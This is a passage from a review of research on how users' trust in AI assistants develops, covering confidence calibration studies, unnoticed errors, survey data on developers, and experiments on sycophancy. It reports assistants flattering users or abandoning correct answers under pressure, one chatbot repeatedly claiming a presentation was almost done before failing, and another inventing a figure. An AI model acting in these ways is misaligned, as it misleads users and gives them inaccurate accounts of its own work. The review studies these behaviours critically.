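Someone who has seen an assistant fail at grammar may also expect less of it when she asks about a picture. Biswas and colleagues compared people's last rating on one task with their first rating on the next, given before they had seen any answers on the new task. A last rating 10 points higher was associated with a first rating 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model.

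Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they see the tasks as unrelated and expect a rational user to start afresh. That standard is too strict, because the same assistant handled all three tasks and a sensible user could take poor grammar as weak evidence about its general quality. People in the betting game also carried some of their distrust from one subject to the other.

Part of the link may come from people who give high ratings to everything. People who scored one point higher on a five-point questionnaire about trusting automation gave first ratings about 8 points higher. The statistical model allows for stable differences between people, but it has data on only two task changes per person. The random order of the tasks gives firmer evidence. When the researchers left people's last rating out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted their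 first rating on the next one. When they included both, only the last rating predicted it. This is consistent with outcomes changing people's view of the assistant and some of that view carrying over to the new task.

Expectations also affect how people respond to advice within a task. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (Cooper, Lim and colleagues, 2025), people tried to spot deepfakes (fakes made with AI). Some saw the AI's advice while deciding and others only after a first judgement, but the timing didn't affect how well they did. A computational model of their decisions suggested that trust changed during the task and affected how willing people were to agree with the AI, depending on how capable they expected it to be.

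If people judge outcomes against expectations, the same mistake should reduce trust more in an assistant they think highly of. The Bayesian benchmark has this property too. With *S* = 10, a first error lowers an estimate of 0.9 by about 8 points and an estimate of 0.4 by about 4.

### Learning to discount overconfidence

So far we have treated trust as a single number, but when an assistant states its confidence, a user can trust some answers more than others. If she finds that its percentages are too high, she can adjust them downward and keep using the assistant. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people learn to do this.

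The study's 200 participants each judged 50 answers, in a median time of nine minutes. In every trial, coloured dots moved on the screen for one second. An AI then named one colour as having the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right, learned immediately whether their judgement was correct, and earned one cent if it was. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue participants had.

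Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four ways of displaying the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time for every participant. The table gives the median confidence that the study's settings imply and the share of correct judgements in the first and last ten trials.

| Condition | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, first ten | Correct judgements, last ten |
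|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfidence | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfidence | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reverse confidence | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount overconfidence, and within 50 answers they did as well as those in the standard condition. They mistook 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers for right ones in the first ten trials, and 19% in the last ten. Someone who knew the pattern from the start could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

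Many participants failed in the reverse-confidence condition, where a higher percentage meant that the answer was more likely to be wrong. In the last 20 trials, 44% of them still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% of participants in the other conditions. Most people apparently assume that higher confidence means a better answer, and many never reversed that assumption despite seeing it repeatedly contradicted.

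#### The two things people learn

Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model in which users learn a baseline trust, *b*, and a weight for the confidence signal, *w*. If the AI states confidence *c* in trial *t*, the user takes the probability that it is right to be *v*, where

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Both logarithms are log odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. With *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, the user takes every percentage at face value. A lower *b* makes her more doubtful at every level of confidence, and a lower *w* makes the difference between 60% and 90% matter less to her. If *w* is negative, she trusts an answer less when the AI states higher confidence in it.

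After each outcome she compares what happened with what she expected. Let *g* be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference δ = *g* − *v* is her prediction error, and it changes both quantities:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_{b,g}\,\delta_t \qquad\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_{w,g}\,\delta_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The α terms are learning rates. Each of the two quantities has one rate for right answers and one for wrong answers, and the researchers estimated all four for every participant. This is again the delta rule, which psychologists call the Rescorla–Wagner rule, applied to both quantities at once.

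The average participant began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they read a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 90% as about 89%. By the end of the overconfidence condition, *b* had dropped to −1.9, and people read 50% as about 13%. In the underconfidence condition, *b* rose to 2.5, and people read 50% as about 92%. In both of these conditions and the standard one, *w* rose to between 2.7 and 2.9, because people found that the stated percentages separated right from wrong answers better than they had assumed.

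In the reverse condition, those who learned ended with an average *w* of −2.15, and those who didn't ended at 0.01. The second group had stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign but never came to see it as a bad one. Their learning rates for *w* were much lower, but this proves little on its own because the researchers had sorted people by how well they did. The similar learning rates for *b* are more informative. They show that general trust changed at about the same speed in both groups, while the groups differed in how readily they reconsidered what the percentages meant.

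The learning rates in the other two miscalibrated conditions were lopsided:

| Condition | Baseline trust, after right answers | Baseline trust, after wrong answers | Weight of confidence, after right answers | Weight of confidence, after wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfidence | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

For example, suppose a new user in the overconfidence condition sees a wrong answer stated with 90% confidence. She had expected it to be right with a probability of 0.89, so δ is −0.89. Her *b* falls by 0.46 × 0.89, or 0.41, and her *w* falls by about 0.10. She will then take a stated confidence of 90% to mean an 82% chance of being right, and 50% to mean 55%, down from 65%. If the answer had been right, she would take the next 90% to mean 92%.

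The two very low learning rates, 0.05 and 0.04, matter less than they appear to, because both are for outcomes where the typical stated confidence was 50%. The log odds of 50% are zero, so these outcomes could hardly change *w* at any learning rate.

#### What people could not have learned this way

The AI's overconfidence in this experiment was unusually easy to correct for. Its wrong answers typically came with 50% confidence, which was too high because answers at that level were almost always wrong, but few people would call a 50% answer confident. Under Li and Steyvers's settings, about 96% of right answers came with at least 80% confidence, compared with only about one in 70 wrong answers. A user who raised her threshold for believing the AI to about 75% would have caught nearly all the errors.

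In the betting game, by contrast, confident errors and right answers were shown with overlapping percentages, so no threshold could have separated them cleanly. Users can learn to correct percentages that are consistently too high, but that doesn't help much when an assistant states the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or never. Their participants learned the outcome of all 50 answers in one session, and the questions were all of one kind. Everyday users rarely get such a series of outcomes, and the assistant usually states its confidence in words, if at all.

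### Do errors weigh more than successes?

The standard view in research on older kinds of automation is that failures affect trust much more strongly than successes, so trust is hard to build and easy to lose (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). Researchers call this a negativity bias.

However, a bigger drop doesn't necessarily mean that errors have more weight. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020), trust follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, which count a person's good and bad experiences (this α is unrelated to the learning rates above). Each success adds *w<sup>s</sup>* to the good ones, each failure adds *w<sup>f</sup>* to the bad ones, and average trust is α/(α + β). With *D* = α + β, a failure moves trust further than a success would when

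$$\alpha\,\frac{w^f}{D + w^f} > \beta\,\frac{w^s}{D + w^s}$$

If both weights are equal, the two fractions cancel, and the condition holds whenever α is larger than β, which means trust is above 50%. Anyone who thinks an assistant is right more often than wrong will therefore react more strongly to its errors than to its correct answers, because the errors are more surprising. To show that errors also weigh more, a study has to separate the effect of their weight from the effect of surprise.

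Li and Steyvers's formula multiplies each learning rate by the prediction error, so the rates measure how much weight people give an outcome separately from how far it differed from what they expected. When the AI was overconfident, errors had more weight than successes for baseline trust (0.46 against 0.29). When it was underconfident, successes had more than three times the weight of errors (0.51 against 0.14), which would not be expected if errors weighed more in general. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about the AI's bias, which are errors when it is overconfident and successes when it is underconfident.

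The conclusion is plausible, but the rates are weaker evidence for it than they seem. At the first question, a user can't know which kind of AI she is using, so she can't know which outcomes to learn from, but the researchers fitted one set of rates to all 50 trials. Over those trials, baseline trust fell when the AI was overconfident and rose when it was underconfident, so the unequal rates may partly be a restatement of those changes.

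In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found slight evidence of a general negativity bias. When the gap between belief and outcome was equally large, the odds that people changed their rating were about 12% lower after a right answer than after a wrong one. But this may be partly because people who already gave high ratings had little room to go higher, and rounding could also contribute. The researchers also fitted several learning models to each person's ten ratings on a task. In 26% of cases, the best fit was a model with separate learning rates for good and bad news. That figure is also uncertain, because in simulations their procedure correctly identified only 40% of the cases generated by this model.

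A cleaner test would start with users who put the assistant's chance of being right at 50%, so that a success and a failure surprise them equally. Half would use an assistant that overstates its confidence, and the other half would use one that understates it. If errors generally affect trust more than successes do, they should do so in both groups. If users learn most from the more informative outcome, errors should have the larger effect only in the group with the overconfident assistant.

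Even that experiment would show every outcome to every user, whereas in everyday use people find out about errors and successes at different rates. They tend to notice a formula that breaks a spreadsheet, but usually not one that works. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and its user finds out about half of the errors but only one in 20 of the right answers. For every 1,000 answers, she will know of 50 errors and 45 successes. Even if she gives each equal weight, she could conclude that the assistant is wrong more often than right. On questions where she can't recognise a mistake, she could instead overestimate how often it is right.

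## Why reliance can outlast errors and falling trust

Some users keep accepting an assistant's answers even though many are wrong, often without ever finding out about the errors. Others notice errors but keep using the assistant because it still saves them work or they have grown used to it. Some of these users say they don't trust it.

### Errors that users never notice

Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and she notices one error in four. She then knows of five errors. If she assumes that the other 95 answers were right, the assistant looks 95% accurate to her. In general, if *a* is the assistant's accuracy and *d* is the share of its errors that she notices, its apparent accuracy is

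$$1 - d(1 - a)$$

An assistant that is right 90% of the time would also look 95% accurate if she noticed only half of its errors. She couldn't use her own experience to tell the two apart, even though one makes twice as many mistakes.

She can still overestimate the assistant's accuracy if she updates her beliefs as the Bayesian benchmark prescribes. If she starts with the correct estimate of 80%, held with a weight of ten checked answers, then 95 apparent successes and five failures raise it to 103/110, or about 94%. The estimate rises because 15 of the apparent successes are errors.

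The speed-dating experiment by Ahn and colleagues fits this account, because bad forecasts did not reduce reliance among people who never saw the outcomes. A user who judges an assistant only by the answers she has checked may instead become too suspicious, because she may confirm few of the correct ones.

The share of errors that a user notices also varies by subject. Suppose an accountant asks an assistant 100 questions about tax and 100 about medicine, and it gets 80 right in each subject. She notices 15 of the 20 errors about tax but only one of the 20 about medicine. The assistant will seem 85% accurate on tax and 99% accurate on medicine, so she will trust it more on medicine, which she is less able to check. The novices in Nourani and colleagues' insect study were in a similar position.

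Regular use might also affect how well people check answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, and the share who used it for difficult problems from 52% to 74%. The share who felt able to check a solution to a difficult problem rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%. Yet respondents rated AI as somewhat more reliable at the end than at the start (4.9 against 4.1 on an eight-point scale).

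Each survey also included four maths problems. On the hardest, which asked respondents to maximise a profit under several constraints, about half of the submitted answers were right each time (50%, 47% and 48%), but the share of respondents who thought their solution was right rose from 64% to 81% and then to 94%. (One summary table in the paper puts accuracy in the last survey at 13%, but the paper's own count of 11 right answers out of 23 gives 48%.) This gap is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because the confidence figures cover only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, while the accuracy figures cover everyone who submitted an answer.

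This study can't show that using AI made anyone worse at checking. Only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three surveys, some people left or joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the last, and that shift alone could change how many people feel able to check a hard problem. Hümmer and colleagues also recorded how able people felt, not how many errors they could find. But if regular use does weaken checking, *d* falls as use rises, and the assistant looks more accurate even though it hasn't improved.

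### Judging an assistant by how often it agrees

A user who never learns the right answers can still compare the assistant's answers with her own. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) ran three randomised experiments to examine the rules of thumb people use to decide whether to rely on a model when they have little or no information about its performance.

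Agreement mattered most on cases where people were confident in their own judgement. When participants had no information about the model's performance, how often it agreed with them on those cases affected how much they relied on it. This effect changed once they saw figures for its overall performance, and it also depended on how confident they were in the cases where they and the model disagreed. Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, the experiments support the claim that agreement itself causes changes in reliance.

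The rule is sensible if the user is usually right and the model reaches its answers independently. Suppose every question has two possible answers. On questions where she feels sure, the user is right with probability *q*, and the assistant is right with probability *p*, whatever she thinks. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With *q* = 0.9, an assistant that is right 80% of the time agrees with her on 74% of these questions, and one that is right 60% of the time agrees on 58%. On these questions, a more accurate assistant agrees with her more often, so she can learn something about its accuracy without seeing an answer key.

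That stops working when the assistant has access to her view. A conventional prediction model works from the data about a case, but people often tell a chat assistant their view when they ask a question. Suppose an assistant repeats her view in a share *s* of cases and answers independently in the rest. Its agreement with her rises to *s* + (1 − *s*)*A*, while its accuracy becomes *sq* + (1 − *s*)*p*. The table compares an independent assistant with one that repeats her view half the time. In the last row, she guesses between two answers, so *q* is 0.5, and tells the assistant her guess.

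| | Independent assistant | Assistant that repeats her view half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on questions where she is sure | 74% | 87% |
| Accuracy on questions where she is sure | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy on questions where she is guessing | 80% | 65% |

A user who judges assistants by how often they agree with her would prefer one that copies her answers. On questions where she is sure, that assistant even does slightly better than one that doesn't copy her, because her answers are usually right. It is right much less often on questions where she is guessing, which are the ones where she needs help. Its errors are also harder for her to notice, because an assistant that repeats her mistake doesn't give her a reason to look something up, as a disagreement would.

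The example shows why judging an assistant by agreement leaves people open to sycophancy, but not how strongly real users respond to it. Researchers have tested that separately in trials with sycophantic assistants. Overall performance figures could help, since they changed the effect of agreement in Lu and Yin's experiments. But everyday users rarely have such figures for the kinds of questions they ask. A high score on a law exam, for example, is little guide to how often an assistant is right about a particular landlord.

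### When use pays despite errors

Users who notice errors may still have good reason to keep using an assistant, and they can do so without accepting its wrong answers if they check what it produces. Most of the evidence from everyday life concerns how often people use assistants, so it reveals less about over-reliance than it may seem to.

Suppose a clerk needs 30 minutes to write a complicated formula and five minutes to check one. If she asks the assistant first, she always spends five minutes checking its formula, plus another 30 writing her own if it is wrong. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, this takes 5 + 30(1 − *p*) minutes on average, which is 11 minutes if it is right 80% of the time and 20 minutes if it is right half the time. Asking saves her time on average as long as the assistant is right more than one time in six, so she could lower her estimate of its accuracy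 from 80% to 20% and still expect to save time by asking.

Her trust should still affect how carefully she checks. Skipping the check saves her another five minutes, but every wrong formula ends up in the payroll. Even when it is reasonable to keep using the assistant, she may come to over-rely on it if she stops checking.

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, give the most detailed picture of people who keep using assistants that have failed them. The team, from Google and the firm Gemic, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and observation in participants' homes and offices. They define agency as a person's ability to act meaningfully on the world. Participants often said that chatbots had increased their agency, for example by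 helping them finish tasks, think more clearly or deal with officials and doctors.

Among participants who reported such gains, errors did not noticeably change how they used the chatbots, even when the consequences were serious. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, because she credited chatbots with helping her to recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and the failed presentation mattered little to her in comparison.

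Sal, a medical student, got investment advice from a chatbot that contained an invented figure, which he discovered only after a long exchange. He said this had not made him more cautious: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." He had used the chatbot without believing it was accurate, so there was no such belief for the error to damage. A German lawyer in the study used chatbots for translation in her practice, though she remarked that they present wrong results very believably.

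The interviews by Beacock and colleagues support the claim that some people keep using an assistant without much trust in its accuracy. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that models based on trust can't adequately explain how people use conversational AI. All the participants were daily users, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after an error, and the study can't show how often that happens. It also can't show that the perceived gains caused people to stay, since people who use a chatbot every day may look for benefits that justify the habit.

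Participants with unpredictable lives, for instance because they lacked money, secure housing or support from friends and family, tended to use chatbots in more sensitive areas and report larger gains. One woman who juggled several jobs and felt estranged from her family called her chatbot her personal trainer, nutritionist and advisor. If perceived gains keep people using chatbots after errors, users with the fewest people to ask for a second opinion may be among the most likely to keep using them.

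Trust can also grow in people who know that a system makes mistakes. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system over time, although they recognised its imperfections. According to de Jong, the study suggests that long-term trust also depends on how transparent and consistent a system is and on the professionals' own values. Because these experts trusted the system, their continued reliance needs a different explanation from Sal's.

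### Familiarity and dependence

People may also come to think better of an assistant simply because they have used it more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked people to talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the model. One had no memory of earlier sessions, another received summaries of them, and the third received a profile based on a questionnaire. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

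Participants rated the chatbot as more competent with each session, by 0.14 points on average (*d* = 0.15 per session), and the rise was similar in all three groups. They also found it more useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to follow its advice, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed about the same. The daily topics included setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. Such questions have no agreed correct answers, so a higher competence rating doesn't mean that participants had seen the chatbot give more correct answers.

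Because participants were randomly assigned, the study can support the conclusion that personalisation did not make perceived competence rise faster. But every group used the chatbot for the same five days, so the study can't establish whether repeated use caused the rise. That would have required a group that used it less often or not at all. The rise might come from familiarity, from participants learning to ask better questions, or from the order of the topics. Nearly 10% of participants dropped out, and if they were the ones who disliked the chatbot, the results may be too favourable.

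After the last session, Akbulut and colleagues tested over-reliance more directly. Participants had to list unusual uses for a household object, with help from the AI, and believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. The three groups accepted similar numbers of these, so personalisation had no detectable effect. Because participants did the task only once, the result can't show whether five days with the chatbot made them more willing to accept bad suggestions.

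*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed people for longer. In 2024, 149 American adults took part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI, and 114 of them answered another survey a year later. Between June 2024 and August 2025, their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20. Their scores for positive attitudes towards AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and those for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17.

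The participants became somewhat more dependent on AI as their opinions of it, good and bad, became milder. This is consistent with people continuing to use AI out of habit after their enthusiasm fades, but the assistants also changed a lot over the year, and Suh and colleagues say they can't separate this from changes in the people. Dependence remained low on average, and only 41% of participants scored higher at the end than at the start. The attitude questions were about AI in general, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that someone trusted their own assistant less.

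The original experiment is a better test of whether use creates a habit. It assigned some participants to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, for example to talk through personal struggles, while the rest used AI as they normally would. A year later, the first group averaged 7.06 for dependence and the second 6.58, a difference well within chance. The assigned use therefore had no clear lasting effect, although groups of 69 and 45 people are too small to rule out a modest one, and the comparison group was free to use AI too.

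Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with other parts of life. One item is about opening a chatbot without having meant to. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the scale. People who reported stronger motives for using AI a year earlier, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, tended to score higher. Statistically, using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for more of this link than how often people used it (standardised indirect effects of 0.32 and 0.10).

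The researchers measured problematic use only once, in the same survey as those purposes, so they can't say which came first. They also didn't record whether participants noticed errors or accepted wrong answers. Still, someone who opens a chatbot to calm down after an argument may not be looking for accurate information, and a factual error would then give her little reason to stop using it.

### Developers who use tools they distrust

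The largest survey evidence that use and trust can move in opposite directions comes from software developers. More than 49,000 took part in the 2025 edition of the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) sums up the results as rising use and falling trust.

According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% of surveyed developers used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. About 79% already used them (47% daily, 18% weekly and 14% monthly or less often). Tech.co's *Survey* reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% to 33% over the same year. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025), and only 3%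 trusted it highly. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) also quotes a Stack Overflow figure that shows a similar drop in trust, from 40% to 29%.

These figures don't follow individual developers, so average trust could fall because new respondents trust AI less than last year's did, even if nobody changed their mind. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers in general. Stack Overflow also changed its question about use in 2025, from yes or no to a choice of frequencies, which may have affected the answers.

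If the same people answered both questions, at least 25% of them use the tools and distrust them, because 79% use them and 46% distrust them. The overlap could be much larger, but the totals don't show whether any daily users distrust the tools, because the 47% who use them daily and the 46% who distrust them add up to less than 100%.

Developers' complaints suggest why someone might use a tool they distrust. ADTmag reports that 66% of surveyed developers said they ran into AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. An almost-right solution can still be worth having if the developer finds the fault quickly. Developers can also run code and see some of its errors, so they may notice more of an assistant's mistakes than people who ask it about history or their health. This could help explain why so many developers distrust tools they use.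 The survey doesn't show how much faulty code they accept.

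## How sycophancy changes trust

An assistant that repeats its users' views might gain their trust without being more accurate. Sycophancy raised trust in some experiments and lowered it in others. In still others, its effect depended on how the assistant expressed its agreement. These results conflict partly because researchers compared sycophantic assistants with alternatives that varied widely.

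### Advice about personal conflicts

The largest experiments found that people trusted sycophantic assistants more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three of them, with 2,405 American participants. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking behaved badly in all four. Participants then read a single reply that either supported what the person had done or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant for eight rounds.

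Participants then rated their performance trust, the belief that an assistant is capable and dependable, and their moral trust, the belief that it is truthful and has integrity. They also said how likely they were to use the assistant again for similar questions. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Experiment | People | Performance trust | Moral trust | Intention to return |
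|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Written dispute, reply said to come from an AI or a human | 801 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, sycophancy raised performance trust by 8%, moral trust by 9% and the intention to return by 13%. It also made people about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. None of the confidence intervals for these effects includes zero.

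Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much.

The main weakness is that the experiments compared an approving assistant with a disapproving one and had no neutral assistant. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the non-sycophantic assistant in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to distrust an assistant that condemned them whatever they said. Cheng and colleagues note that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to build. Their results establish that people trust an approving assistant more than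 a disapproving one, but not that they trust it more than a balanced one.

### Factual questions and open flattery

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found that sycophancy lowered trust. The study's 100 participants answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, they gave a first answer, could consult an assistant, and then gave a final answer. They had to consult the assistant on the first question but could skip it on the other two. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version built to agree with whatever they said.

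Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. Trust ratings rose in the first group and fell in the second, but every item changed by less than one point on a five-point scale.

Carro calls the figures of 47 and 29 demonstrated trust, but they measure reliance, and not very well. The sycophantic assistant agreed with people's first answers, so anyone who typed in the question and then kept their own answer counted as following it. The gap between the two figures may mostly reflect how many people stopped consulting the assistant. Carro also excluded 70 other participants, some because the sycophantic assistant had given accurate answers instead of agreeing with them. That reason could apply to only one group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

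Sun and Wang varied flattery and agreement separately. Their 224 participants chatted with an assistant about driverless cars for about six minutes. It began with a balanced overview and asked for their opinion. After that it either took their side or kept presenting both sides, and it either paid them compliments or stayed neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7:

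| | Kept presenting both sides | Took the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| **Complimentary** | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| **Neutral** | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Users found the complimentary assistant less authentic when it took their side, but found the neutral one more authentic when it did. One man whose assistant complimented him and agreed with him compared it to a "yes man". Another, whose assistant agreed in a neutral tone, thought it agreed because he was making good points.

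Sun and Wang conclude that changing sides lowers trust in a complimentary assistant and raises it in a neutral one. Their evidence is indirect. They found the significant interaction in authenticity (p = 0.033) and linked it to trust through a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable. Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so some may have called the assistant authentic because they already trusted it.

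In the same analysis, Sun and Wang also link sycophancy to higher trust in two ways. Participants felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws when the assistant took their side, and compliments made it feel more like a person. The overall effect of sycophancy on trust therefore depends on whether these gains outweigh the loss of authenticity.

### Trust in an assistant that puts accuracy first

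*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of an assistant, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective version, designed to resist pressure, had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, change its position only for a good reason, and remain respectful. The mildly sycophantic version looked for merit in the user's view and criticised it gently, while the strongly sycophantic version put agreement before factual accuracy.

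Naveed and Fain first ran the four versions through standard tests:

| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the question contains no user's view | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after a simulated user keeps pushing another answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepts the user's framing without question | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
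| Clears both parties when each tells its side of a conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

The instructions barely affected what the model could answer without pressure, but they greatly affected what it would still say under pressure. The first two rows use different sets of questions, so results can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

In the first of two user studies, 200 people discussed content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions. The objective assistant averaged 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. It also scored lower than the other three versions on respect and satisfaction. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of the three measures.

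People who talked to the objective assistant changed their opinions about as often as everyone else, in a little over a third of discussions. But they lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. The overall test for differences in lost confidence just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so this result needs to be replicated.

The second study tested whether the objective assistant's criticism was useful. Another 198 people drafted two emails, asked their assistant for feedback at least twice and revised the drafts. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for those with the baseline. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, since expert advice can do little to improve a complaint about the wrong headphones.

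The accuracy figures come from automated tests, while the trust ratings come from discussions of policy, in which no participant saw the objective assistant keep a correct answer that the others abandoned. The participants therefore did not knowingly prefer an inaccurate assistant. The objective assistant's instructions changed both how much it agreed and its tone, so its low trust ratings may reflect the disagreement, the tone or both.

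### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of comparison explains a good deal:

| Study | Alternative to the sycophantic assistant | Subject | Trust in the sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One that disapproves | Personal conflicts | Higher |
| Carro | Standard ChatGPT | Facts | Lower |
| Sun and Wang | One that presents both sides | Driverless cars | Lower if complimentary, higher if neutral (indirect evidence) |
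| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary assistant | Policy | No significant difference |

Ordinary assistants are already sycophantic. Naveed and Fain's baseline assistant agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of survey questions, where 50% would be neutral. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also confirmed that the sycophantic assistant in their live chat endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

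Their experiment therefore compared roughly ordinary agreement with disapproval, much as Naveed and Fain compared the baseline with the objective version. In both cases, people had less trust in the assistant that challenged them. When Carro's experiment and Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions tested more than ordinary agreement, trust fell or stayed about the same. None of these results shows that making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic would raise trust further.

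The experiments also differ in whether users can check the answer, how obvious the agreement is, and whether the subject is factual or personal. These differences may matter too.

#### Whether users can check the answer

If sycophancy lowers trust only by producing errors, people should react to it only when they learn the right answer. Carro showed half of each group the right answer after each question. Among people using the sycophantic assistant, reported trust fell significantly in those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not in those who didn't (p = 0.26). Carro doesn't report a test of whether the two changes differed, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

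Reliance on the sycophantic assistant fell even among people who had not seen the right answers. Of the 25 people in this group, 16 followed it throughout, as did 13 of the 25 who had seen the answers. About nine people in the first group therefore stopped following it at some point, compared with no more than three of all 50 people with standard ChatGPT. Of the 16 who kept following it, 15 said its answers were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 attributed this to its tendency to agree with them.

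So people can come to distrust a sycophantic assistant without having the correct answers to compare against, at least when its agreement is as exaggerated as Carro says it was in her study. Checking answers can't explain Sun and Wang's results either, because there was no correct opinion about driverless cars for their participants to look up.

#### How conspicuous the agreement is

Sun and Wang's experiment supports this explanation best because they assigned the assistant's tone at random. One result from Cheng and colleagues' first experiment also supports it. A warm, human-like style reduced sycophancy's 0.61-point gain in moral trust by an estimated 0.57 points. However, the confidence interval only just excluded zero, and the style made no significant difference to performance trust.

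Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic assistant gave way to users far more than the baseline did, yet people did not trust it significantly less. They may not have noticed the sycophancy. In a discussion of a four-day week that lasts three or four exchanges, someone who is told her view is sensible has little reason to suspect that the assistant would have said the same about the opposite view. Naveed and Fain didn't ask participants whether they had noticed any sycophancy, so the study can't show whether this explanation is right.

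#### Whether the subject is factual or personal

Trust may have fallen in Carro's experiment and risen in those of Cheng and colleagues because people want different things when they ask for a fact than when they describe a personal conflict. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants information she doesn't have, so repeating her guess doesn't help her. If she describes a quarrel with her sister, she may want support as well as judgement, and approval gives her part of what she wants.

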